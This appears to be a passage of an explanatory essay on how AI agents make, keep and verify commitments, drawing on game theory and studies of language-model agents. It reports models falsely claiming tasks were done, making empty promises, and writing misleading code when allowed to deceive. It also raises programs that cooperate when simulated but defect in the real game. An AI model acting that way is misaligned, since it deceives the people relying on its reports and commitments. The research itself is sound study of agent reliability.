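Shi and colleagues explain Llama's losses by a difference in what the models take an announcement to mean:

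1. The other agents announce that they will order cheap.
2. Llama treats these announcements as commitments and orders cheap to match them.
3. The others treat all announcements as cheap talk and order expensive.
4. The bill is now 34, so each agent pays 6.8. Llama gets 5 − 6.8 = −1.8, and each of the others gets 10 − 6.8 = 3.2.

The gap appeared in the first round, before any agent had seen how the others behaved, and lasted all ten rounds. If the agents had only needed to learn one another's habits, they should have closed it.

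This explanation is plausible for the GPT-5.2 groups, but other results count against it. If the four others always order expensive, Llama gets 2 by joining them and −1.8 by ordering cheap. On that assumption, its averages of 0.82 with GPT-5.2 and 0.02 with Claude imply that it ordered cheap in about 31% and 52% of rounds, respectively. Yet when Llama announced first, the GPT-5.2 agents' announcements were false 79% of the time and the Claude agents' only 14%, so the Claude agents must usually have said that they would order expensive. Llama ordered cheap more often in the group that gave it more honest warning, which we would not expect if false announcements had misled it.

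Llama did not treat its own announcements as binding either, since it broke about half of them in these groups. In all-Llama groups, agents heard one another announce that they would order the expensive option and ordered the cheap one anyway. A general tendency to order the cheap option, which the older Llama model also showed in the one-round games, may explain part of this. It can't explain all of it, because Llama ordered the cheap option far less often among other models than in all-Llama groups.

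The pattern also reversed when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents. The Llama agents averaged 4.38 and the GPT-5.2 agents averaged 1.53. The proposed explanation does not predict this reversal.

A payoff gap also doesn't always mean that one agent has exploited another. In El Farol, a lone Claude agent averaged 7.40, while the four Llama agents with it averaged 0.04. Llama agents nearly always stayed home, which left the bar empty for Claude. They earned almost nothing in all-Llama groups too.

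### What a recipient can assume about meaning

A buyer's agent may misjudge a supplier's announcement by assuming that the supplier's agent follows through as often as it does itself. Suppose the buyer's agent runs on a model that does what it announces 90% of the time in deals like this one, and the supplier's agent runs on a model that does so 40% of the time. With goods worth 100 and a payment of 60, the buyer's agent would expect an average gain of 0.9 × 100 − 60 = 30, but the buyer would lose an average of 20, since 0.4 × 100 − 60 = −20.

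The buyer's agent can at least ask whether "I will reserve capacity" is a plan or a promise, and what the supplier will do if its plans change. The answer would clear up an honest misunderstanding, but it would not stop a supplier that understands the promise and prefers to break it, because the answer does not bind the supplier either. Shi and colleagues have not yet tested whether explicit instructions about the meaning of announcements would reduce the payoff gaps. They recommend testing the particular models together before relying on them, and the results support that advice whatever caused Llama's losses.

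Trust scores also need careful interpretation because they may not reflect earnings. When Llama announced first, its average trust in the Claude agents rose from 2.1 in the first five rounds to 3.3 in the last five, even though it earned almost nothing over the ten. The scores tracked whether agents did what they said, so a Claude agent that announced "expensive" and ordered it deserved a good score. A buyer's agent should keep a separate record of whether dealing with the supplier has been profitable.

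### Conditional promises

All of these games used unconditional announcements, such as "I will order cheap". No known experiment has tested a language model that makes an explicit conditional promise, sees the other side meet the condition, and can then gain by breaking its word. The assistants in Wei and colleagues' release experiment made conditional promises but had nothing to gain by breaking them. CoopEval, a recent benchmark, measures whether models cooperate, not whether they keep their commitments. No one seems to have published a repeat of either study by Shi's group with newer models.

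The results could differ in either direction. A supplier's agent that has received 60 in return for its promise might take the promise more seriously than a diner takes its remark about what it will order, as most of Beller's students did when the listener had done his or her part. But the agent might also take its promise less seriously, because it would already have the money, whereas the diners chose without knowing what the others would do.

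## Conditional commitments that bind

Every agent in those experiments could break its promises. If an agent can't break a promise, the recipient only has to judge whether the agent will be able to keep it, not whether it will choose to.

### One binding promise

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate has to be conditional as well as binding to get the other player to cooperate. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose Ann makes a binding promise, and Ben sees it before he chooses. If she promises to cooperate whatever he does, he defects to get 3 instead of 2, but if she promises to cooperate if and only if he does, he cooperates because defecting would get him only 1.

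The "if" part of Ann's promise has to bind her, because once Ben has cooperated, she would rather defect. The "only if" part doesn't have to, because she would want to defect against a defector anyway. Ben also has to know about the promise before he chooses. Otherwise he defects, as he would in the ordinary game, and so does she.

Unconditional promises are more useful in some other games. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian et al., 2025) cites work by the economist Ludovic Renou in which a player gives up some of its options in advance. This can encourage others to cooperate if the options were threatening, but it can't bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

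### When both promises are conditional

Ben may want the same protection as Ann and promise to cooperate if and only if she does. They both keep their promises if they both cooperate, but also if they both defect.

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) illustrates the problem with two people, Ann and Ben, planning a holiday. If each promises to go if and only if the other goes, they can keep their promises by both going or both staying at home. But if Ann promises to go if and only if Ben goes, and Ben promises to go if and only if Ann stays at home, they cannot both keep their promises.

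Bastianello and Ismail suppose that the players hand their promises to a computer or a trusted third party, which follows a fixed rule. If one consistent outcome is at least as good for everyone as any other, the players get it. Otherwise they have disagreed, and everyone gets the worst payoff in the game. Ann and Ben would both cooperate only because of this rule, since their promises alone would have allowed them both to defect.

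The supplier and buyer who each waited for the other to act first had the same circular dependency. They could resolve it in at least four ways while both keeping their conditions.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose Ann and Ben each submit a computer program to play for them, and each program can read the other's text. The simplest way for them to cooperate is to each submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) credits this program to the economist R. Preston McAfee. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) quotes the same idea from Moshe Tennenholtz, who in 2004 introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs in which no player could gain by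 replacing their own.

If Ann submits this program, Ben gets 2 by submitting an exact copy. If he submits anything else, her program defects and he gets at most 1. This avoids the circularity because the program only compares characters and doesn't have to predict what the other program will do. Ben only has to check that the two texts match and that Ann's text is the program that will run.

But an extra space or a renamed variable is enough to make the programs defect. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite Peters and Szentes's 2012 objection that such devices cooperate only with the exact programs their designers had in mind. Two companies that wrote their agents separately would first have to agree on the exact text of the program.

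A more flexible program would look for a proof that the other program will cooperate. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues studied in 2014. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem bound to wait for each other forever, but a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate:

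1. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose P has a proof. Each FairBot would find it, learn that the other will cooperate, and cooperate. P would then be true.
3. Step 2 relies only on how the programs work, so the FairBots' proof system can itself prove the sentence "If P has a proof, then P is true."
4. Löb's theorem says that if a proof system can prove that sentence about a statement, it can prove the statement too.
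5. P therefore has a proof. Both FairBots find it, and both cooperate.

Step 4 can't be used to prove arbitrary statements, because the system can't usually prove a sentence like the one in step 3. It can here because a FairBot acts on the proof it finds, and so makes P true. No similar argument leads to mutual defection, since FairBot defects only when it finds no proof. FairBot also defects against a program that always defects, provided that its proof system proves only true statements.

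Two FairBots can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways, but Ben has more to inspect. He must check that Ann's program will act on a proof, that its rules of proof are sound, and that it will search long enough. His own program must also be simple enough for hers to prove things about. Lin and colleagues point out that no general method can determine what every possible program will do.

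Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that proof-based cooperation has worked only for agents written in a specially designed logical language. In an open tournament in 2013, programs written in an ordinary programming language received each other's code, but the top three ignored it and played at random.

Ann's program could instead run Ben's program to see what it does. But if his program also runs hers, each simulation starts another and the process never ends. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability *e*. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

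If both players use this program, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright. The program that started that simulation copies its move, and so does each earlier program, back to the two real players, who both cooperate. If *e* is 0.05, this takes 19 nested simulations on average.

Ben might try to exploit the outright cooperation. If his program always defects, Ann's cooperates with probability *e* and otherwise copies his defection. His average payoff is

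3*e* + 1(1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*e*.

He would get 2 by submitting a copy of her program and 1 + 2*e* by always defecting, so copying is better if *e* < 0.5. With *e* at 0.05, always defecting would get him only 1.1. Cooperating some of the time doesn't help either, because a program that cooperates with probability *q* gets him 1 + 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1.

Ben must therefore check the size of *e* in Ann's program. Ann needs to be sure that Ben's program can't distinguish a simulation from the real game. If it could, it might cooperate whenever she simulated it and defect in the real game.

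### A joint plan that everyone must accept

The fourth method does not require anyone to reveal a program. Zhu and colleagues call it a Markov commitment game, and each round has three stages:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and accepts or rejects the whole plan.
3. If everyone accepts, the plan binds them all. If anyone rejects it, every agent is free to choose its own action.

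Suppose Ann and Ben both propose to cooperate. If both accept, they get 2 each. If either rejects, neither is bound, so both defect and get 1 each. Accepting is safe for Ann because she is bound only if Ben is too. If Ben proposed to defect instead, she would reject the plan.

Each player accepts a fixed list of actions rather than a promise that refers to another promise, so the commitments are not circular. The recipient must check what the plan requires, whether everyone has accepted it, and whether something will enforce it. In the experiments, the simulated environment carried out accepted plans automatically. A real supplier and buyer would need some technical or legal means of enforcement.

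Zhu and colleagues trained agents to play such games by trial and error. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept cooperation, but still defected when no joint plan was in force. Agents trained separately without this system ended up defecting. In a public goods game with up to ten players, agents accepted more than 99% of joint plans when the training also penalised proposals that would leave someone worse off.

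Longer plans can allow agreements that are impossible in a single round. In another game, each player has a selfish action and a generous one. If one is selfish and the other generous, the selfish player gets 2 and the generous one loses 1. If both make the same choice, both get 0. No plan for one round benefits both players, but if they take turns being selfish, each gains 1 every two rounds. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns.

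Even so, the system does not guarantee cooperation. If Ann expects Ben to reject every plan, she loses nothing by rejecting them too, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

### Why binding promises can still lead to bad deals

In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a general result about how much conditional commitments can achieve. It is a folk theorem, the usual name in game theory for a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. In a two-player game, suitable commitment devices can support any pair of average payoffs that meets two requirements:

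- The players could produce those payoffs by some combination of actions, including a random one.
- Each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the other did its best to hold it down.

DiGiovanni and Clifton explain that each device carries out its part of a target plan if the other player uses the right device, and otherwise punishes that player. The theorem assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, that each device responds correctly to the other, and that neither player can override its device. The commitments are voluntary, so a player may play the original game without committing.

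In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation, which pays 2 each, therefore meets both requirements, but mutual defection does too. So do some very unequal deals. Suppose Ann's device offers to cooperate 60% of the time if Ben always cooperates, and to defect all the time if he doesn't. If he agrees, their average payoffs are:

- Ann: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4
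- Ben: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

Ben gets only 1 if he refuses, so he does better by accepting. Ann keeps her promise, but Ben still gets less than the 2 that equal cooperation would have given him. A recipient that checks only whether a promise binds would miss this problem.

Larger groups can do even worse. Bastianello and Ismail show that with four or more players, conditional promises can support any outcome if a disagreement gives everyone the worst payoff. The players can arrange their promises so that anyone who changes a promise causes a disagreement. Then nobody can gain by changing their promise alone, however bad the outcome is.

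### Threats and the race to commit

Ann's offer to Ben was partly a threat, and binding devices make threats as believable as promises. If the friend who bluffed that he would go home over the choice of film could bind himself to leave, the others would have to believe him. Bastianello and Ismail trace this point to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that a player could benefit from an irreversible commitment that served as a threat.

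The power to make binding threats gives each side a reason to commit before the other does. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé illustrate the danger with two AI assistants that have to arrange a meeting for their owners. The owners meet only if the assistants choose the same time slot. In this version, the assistants act for Ann and Ben, and Ann's payoff comes first:

| | Ben's assistant: slot 1 | Ben's assistant: slot 2 | Ben's assistant: slot 3 |
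|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's assistant: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann's assistant: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann's assistant: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ann's assistant binds itself to slot 1 and Ben's sees this in time, Ben's does best to agree, which gives Ann 3 and Ben 1 instead of 0. Ben's assistant could do the same with slot 2, so each has an incentive to commit first. But if both commit before seeing the other's commitment, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Researchers often call this problem a commitment race.

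The collision can happen even if both assistants act sensibly on their beliefs. Suppose Ann's assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that Ben's will give way to a firm demand. Demanding slot 1 is then worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on average, while accepting slot 2 is worth 1, so Ann's assistant makes the demand. If Ben's assistant reasons the same way, it demands slot 2, and both owners get nothing. In this game, a firm demand looks worthwhile to an assistant whenever it thinks the other has more than a one-third chance of giving way.

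A recipient could try to discourage threats by binding itself in advance never to give in. This would work only if the other side learned of this commitment before binding itself to a threat, which is another reason to commit early.

Safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced, are a partial answer. These changes to the players' strategies never leave anyone worse off than the original strategies would, and sometimes leave someone better off. For example, two parties about to fight over a territory could tell their representatives to accept a lottery instead, in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. The expected division is the same, but nobody has to fight.

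DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements from programs that can renegotiate. Each assistant keeps its original program as a default. If both are willing to renegotiate, they work out what would happen if they followed their defaults. If the result would be wasteful and both assistants' rules pick the same better outcome, they choose that outcome. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. In the meeting example, the assistants could agree to choose slot 3 whenever their defaults would collide. Ann would still get 3 if Ben's default gave way, but she would get 1 instead of 0 if their defaults would have collided.

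DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to do worse by being willing to renegotiate if it is certain that others won't punish it for being willing. Players are also willing to renegotiate at least as far as the lowest payoff each could get from an efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are (3, 1) and (1, 3), so this lowest payoff is 1 for each owner.

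The floor rules out the worst result but doesn't settle who gets the 3. It also makes firm demands less risky, because if a collision gives each owner 1, neither assistant loses anything when Ann's demands slot 1 and Ben's demands slot 2. They may then end up in slot 3 every time, although slot 1 or slot 2 would have been better for one owner and no worse for the other. The proofs also assume that the programs can read each other exactly, which real agents may not be able to do.

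### Sharing secrets on conditions

A promiser may be able to prove that it can keep its promise but fear what else the proof would reveal. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries disputing territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if Country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is weak or strong. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little, and Country 2 chooses to fight if its army is strong.

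Country 2 could avoid this war by letting inspectors see its army and confirm its strength. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and Country 1 could use this information to make a surprise attack. Without the inspections, Country 1 would have to guess the weak point, and it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries go to war.

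DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that discloses information only if the other side's device is bound to use it as agreed. Country 2 would admit the inspectors if and only if Country 1 had bound itself to a fair division and no surprise attack. A supplier's proof that production costs 40 might reassure a buyer that the supplier won't go bankrupt, but it might also lead the buyer to offer 41 instead of 60. With the same kind of device, the supplier could safely open its accounts to a buyer's agent that was bound not to use them in bargaining.

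A folk theorem for these devices guarantees an equilibrium for every achievable set of payoffs that gives each player at least what it would expect if the others punished it while keeping their own information secret. These equilibria include the fully efficient outcomes that meet this requirement, some of which earlier commitment devices could not support because players would have gained by lying about their private information.

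The theorem assumes that players can withhold information but not falsify it, and that they can all observe a trustworthy random signal. Its devices recognise only particular other devices, which is also the weakness of comparing program text. DiGiovanni and Clifton address this with a version based on simulation, but wrote in 2023 that current systems lacked the necessary abilities.

### What language models do with binding agreements

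All these results concern ideal players. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use such arrangements. Six models, each prompted to maximise its own points, played four games in which selfish choices hurt the group: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which players gain by undercutting each other's prices. The models played in every possible combination, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions.

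The study compared the ordinary one-round games with four kinds of arrangement:

- **Repetition:** the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and could see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players changed partners each round and could see a new partner's recent record. In one version, they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players could let a mediator choose for them, under rules that everyone had seen.
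- **Contracts:** players could agree to payments that depended on what each of them did.

Mediation and contracts bind agents, while repetition and reputation do not. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegated to it, and defect on behalf of a player that delegated alone. A contract could require a defector to pay the other player 2, which would make cooperating the better choice whatever the other player did. Against a cooperator, a player would get 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. Against a defector, it would get 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, since the two payments would cancel out.

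Each model had to design and propose its own mediator or contract. The players then voted, and each decided whether to use the winning proposal. In the results below, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which the more successful models gradually became more common.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | Average after selection |
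|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any arrangement, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Both binding arrangements did better than either non-binding one, although the margins of error for mediation (±0.08) and repetition (±0.14) overlap. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. In the selection results, the shortfall nearly vanished when weaker models became rare, which suggests that those models caused much of it. These results also suggest that repeated dealing between capable agents can work almost as well as a binding agreement.

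Payoffs under contracts varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash, run without step-by-step reasoning, averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. GPT-4o averaged 0.45 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Because contracts move points from one player to another, they can raise the total and still leave one side with a poor deal. A buyer's agent should work out its own payoff under every outcome a contract mentions before accepting.

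In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts the models wrote made cooperation at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other players did. In the trust game, every model except Claude wrote such contracts only 50% to 67% of the time.

The experiment enforced every contract perfectly, so it shows how well models design and accept binding agreements, not how they would behave if they could break the agreements. Tewolde and colleagues note that mutual defection remained an equilibrium under all four arrangements. The models' success therefore depended partly on each model expecting the others to take part.

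### When language models read each other's programs

The program-based methods need agents that can understand code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. The models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

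That accuracy is encouraging, but the test covers only half of a conditional promise. It leaves out what happens when the opponent defects, so a program that cooperates with everyone gives the same answer as one that cooperates only with cooperators. The programmers were also not trying to fool a language model, as a dishonest supplier might.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a coin-collecting game on a grid, where taking the other player's coins hurts that player. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds. Before each new match, the agents could read the program their opponent had used in the last one and rewrite their own. The programs could also read each other's code while playing.

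One group of agents had instructions only to maximise their score. A second group also had to avoid deception and exploitation, and a third could deceive when it helped. The agents told to avoid deception mostly wrote defences against their opponents' tactics. Those allowed to deceive tried hardest to exploit weaknesses, and only they regularly used misleading code, but they did not score much better than their opponents.

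The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also got simpler, and many became variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat needs only a record of past moves, so the cooperation may come more from repeated play than from open code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not run a comparison with hidden code that would separate the two effects.

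They also simulated populations in which successful types of agent became more common. In the coin game, the pure score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. The agents could read each other's code, but this was not enough to drive out deception.

Agents can also publish their conditions in ordinary language. In Glass's game, one player sees a written description of the other's strategy, then decides whether to share a sum equally or keep it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' descriptions and works out what the first player's strategy requires. Glass had nine strategies play each other in both roles. Mirror, which shares if and only if the other would share with it, came first with 59.1 points, and a strategy that never shares came last with 40.4.

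When Mirror meets a copy of itself, the descriptions allow both to share or both to refuse, just as Ann's and Ben's promises did. Claude chose sharing. Two other models judged the same 81 pairings, and each agreed with at least 78 of Claude's decisions. Nothing in the strategies required sharing, however, and Glass attributes the choice to the judge. Before two agents rely on a language model's interpretation of their conditional promises, each should find out which model it is and how it settles such cases.

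## Checking ability, conditions and performance

CoopEval enforced every contract perfectly, and most theory of binding promises assumes that each side can see what the other has committed to. In an ordinary deal, a buyer's agent has to check for itself whether the supplier's agent can do what it promises, whether it has bound itself to do so, and whether the tests have passed and the goods have shipped.

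### Promises that software cannot keep

A chatbot that replies "I'll remind you tomorrow" may be promising something impossible. Many chatbots run only when someone sends them a message, so nothing will happen tomorrow unless the user writes first. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, use the title phrase for a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out. The runtime is the system that determines when the agent runs and what it remembers. Such a promise can fail in three ways:

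- **Capability:** the agent has no means of doing the act. It says "I'll email you the summary" but has no email tool.
- **Temporal:** the agent will not be running at the right moment and cannot schedule anything. The reminder is an example.
- **Agentive:** someone else has to act, and the agent cannot pass the task on. It says "A colleague will call you back", but no colleague will hear about it.

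An agent that has the right tool can still fail to use it. If an agent with a scheduler promises a reminder, it must call the scheduler before it hands control back to the user. Otherwise, Tang and colleagues call the promise unanchored. An agent may also say "Done! Reminder set" without setting one, which is a false claim rather than a promise.

The supplier's "once tests pass I will ship" could fail because its agent has no access to the shipping system, isn't running when the results come in, or depends on a warehouse team that it cannot instruct. Timing is less of a problem if the agent is due to act on the buyer's next message, because that message will start it. This gives the buyer another reason to pass on the test results, and it should repeat the original terms in case the agent has no memory of them.

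To measure how often models make such promises, Tang and colleagues collected 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and things to remember next time. They put each request to a model in five setups: no tools, basic tools such as a clock and calculator, and the basic tools plus one of a scheduler, a memory or a ticket system for passing work to human staff. In half the runs, they told the model in its instructions when the agent ran and what it could remember. In the other half, the model had to infer this.

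With no tools and nothing stated, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of their responses as a general assistant. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% of responses and a false claim in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model, failed in 4.4% and usually explained that it could not do what the user wanted.

A scheduler reduced the open-weight models' failure rate to 14.8%. Of the promises that needed a tool call, these models left 7.6% unanchored, not counting replies that mainly asked for a missing detail such as the time. With the scheduler, Gemma made no unanchored promises, and GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of 1.2% was too low to distinguish from zero, although Tang and colleagues conclude that such promises remain in every model.

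When models played a customer-support agent for an energy company without tools, they failed less often (30.6%), but 27.3% of their commitments were empty promises about what other people would do, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant. A supplier's agent also speaks for an organisation, so a buyer should be especially careful with promises such as "our team will contact you".

The 45.9% figure depends heavily on the requests, just over half of which Tang and colleagues wrote from templates. Across both roles, the models failed on 51.7% of the template requests, 26.2% of those taken from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of those from customer-support records. The automated checker that labelled the responses was stricter than human annotators, and allowing for its false alarms would lower the 45.9% to no less than 31.5%. The checker used GPT-6.1 Sol, so that model labelled its own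 replies. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, fewer than 1 reply in 500 contained an empty commitment or a false claim, mainly because users seldom asked for anything to happen later, whereas a buyer's agent does ask for this.

### What it costs to prevent empty promises

An agent that refused everything would never make an empty promise, so Tang and colleagues also counted needless refusals, in which the agent declined something it could have done. They tried three fixes on the open-weight models:

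| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | |
| State the facts about the runtime | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Also order the agent to call the right tool or say no | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite failures | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

Knowing the facts stopped the agent from making many promises it had no means to keep, but did not get it to use its scheduler. Direct orders removed more failures but also made the agent refuse more often to set reminders it could have set. Rewriting looks best, although it raised needless refusals by 5.0 points in the memory setup. Its results are also somewhat inflated, because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and then scored them. Rewriting also changes only the wording of the reply,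 so it gives a user who wanted a reminder an honest answer but does not set the reminder.

A buyer cannot install these fixes in the supplier's agent, but it can ask for evidence that the agent has used its tools, such as a reservation that the buyer can look up in the supplier's booking system. A reservation number in a message is weaker evidence, since an agent that falsely claims to have reserved capacity could also invent the number. The buyer should also check the date and quantity, because Tang and colleagues counted a promise as anchored if the agent had called a suitable tool, even if it had entered the wrong day. Even a reservation with the correct details does not show that the factory has the machines or the steel.

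### Seeing that a commitment has been made

Suppose the supplier can ship, and its agent reports that it has placed a deposit with a marketplace, which it will forfeit if the supplier doesn't ship. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, attribute to Schelling the view that a useful commitment must be both irreversible and reliably communicated to the other side. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed how much can depend on the reliability of that communication.

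His example has a leader and a follower. It resembles two firms choosing how much to produce, where the leader can choose a large or a normal output and the follower a small or a normal one. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs, with the leader's first:

| | Follower: small | Follower: normal |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: large** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: normal** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

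If both choose at once, the leader does better with normal output whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is normal output, and each gets 4. But if the leader goes first and the follower sees its choice, the leader should choose large output. The follower then chooses small output because it prefers 2 to 1, and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower sees only a report of the leader's choice, and the report is wrong 1% of the time:

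1. Suppose the follower is certain that the leader will choose large output.
2. If the report says "normal", the follower concludes that the report is wrong and still chooses small.
3. The follower therefore chooses small whatever the report says.
4. The leader can now switch to normal output and get 6 instead of 5.

Therefore, in no equilibrium is the leader certain to choose large output. If neither firm chooses at random, the only equilibrium is for both to choose normal output. The follower then treats any report of large output as a mistake, so a leader that really chose it would get 3 instead of 4. The same argument works even if the report is wrong only one time in a million.

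van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with set probabilities. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium close to full commitment. With 1% noise, the leader chooses large output 99% of the time. The follower always chooses small after a report of "large", and about 49% of the time after a report of "normal".

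Neither player can gain by changing its own probabilities. A report of "normal" is equally likely to be a true report of a rare lapse (0.01 × 0.99) or a false report of large output (0.99 × 0.01), so the follower has reason to take it seriously. The risk that the follower will respond with normal output keeps the leader from lapsing more often. The leader gets about 4.99 on average, almost all the benefit of committing. Turocy finds that such an equilibrium exists as long as the reports are right at least 75% of the time.

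Both equilibria are mathematically sound, but experiments can show which one players reach. Huck and Müller had students in Berlin play a similar game for five rounds, changing partners each time, with 20 leaders at each noise level. With 1% noise, the number of leaders who chose the committing action rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. These results support van Damme and Hurkens, at least for people with some practice.

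Software may learn differently. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, studied mathematical models in which players gradually adopt more successful strategies. Nearly all of the models could end up at the outcome without commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* reaches a similar result when reports are accurate but cost the follower a little to obtain. Commitment then loses its value if the players are fully rational, but regains it if they are not.

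In the supplier's deal, the danger is that the buyer becomes so sure of the penalty that it stops caring about the confirmation. Suppose the penalty is large enough to make the supplier ship, and the marketplace's confirmation is wrong 1% of the time. The buyer always pays when it receives a confirmation, and pays a fraction *q* of the time when it does not. A supplier that has lodged the penalty earns 20 if the buyer pays, and one that has not can keep the 60. Lodging the penalty is more profitable if

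20(0.99 + 0.01*q*) > 60(0.01 + 0.99*q*), which gives *q* < 0.32.

If the buyer pays without a confirmation more than about a third of the time, a selfish supplier does better by skipping the penalty.

When a commitment is a program, special hardware can make it easier to check. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer meant to stop even its own operating system from reading or altering what runs inside. The hardware can use remote attestation to prove to an outsider that particular code is running in a genuine protected area. A buyer that has inspected the supplier's program can therefore confirm that the supplier is running it. Researchers have shown, however, that timing and patterns of memory use can leak information from these areas. Attestation also doesn't show that the buyer has understood the program,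 or that the supplier owns any goods.

### Establishing that the tests passed

Even if the supplier has bound itself to ship "once tests pass", someone has to establish whether they passed, and later whether the goods arrived. The buyer has several ways to do this, and each leaves something to trust:

| Method | What it proves | What the buyer must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | What the buyer's own agent saw or measured | Its instruments, and that the goods it saw are the goods it will get |
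| Third-party report | What the laboratory says it found | The laboratory's skill and honesty, and the source of its samples |
| Signed record | That the holder of a particular key signed this exact text | That the text is true and nobody has stolen the key |
| Escrow | That a third party holds the money | The holder, and its judgment of whether to pay it out |
| Smart contract | That a program will pay when it receives a set input | The code, the system that runs it, and whoever supplies the input |

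A buyer that tests the goods itself relies on the fewest intermediaries, but it can seldom test every unit. If the supplier picks the samples, it may give the buyer or an independent laboratory its only good units. The laboratory should draw the samples at random from the crates that the supplier will ship. A digital signature on the laboratory's report shows that nobody has altered it and makes it hard to disown, but doesn't improve the tests.

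Escrow can give the supplier a reason to ship. Suppose an escrow holder takes the buyer's 60, pays the supplier when good units arrive, and otherwise returns the money. The supplier now earns 20 if it ships and nothing if it doesn't, so it ships. The holder doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. If there is a probability *r* that it pays a supplier that hasn't shipped, not shipping earns 60*r* on average. As long as the holder recognises genuine deliveries, shipping is better whenever *r* is below one third. However, the buyer still loses 60 each time the holder pays for goods that never arrived.

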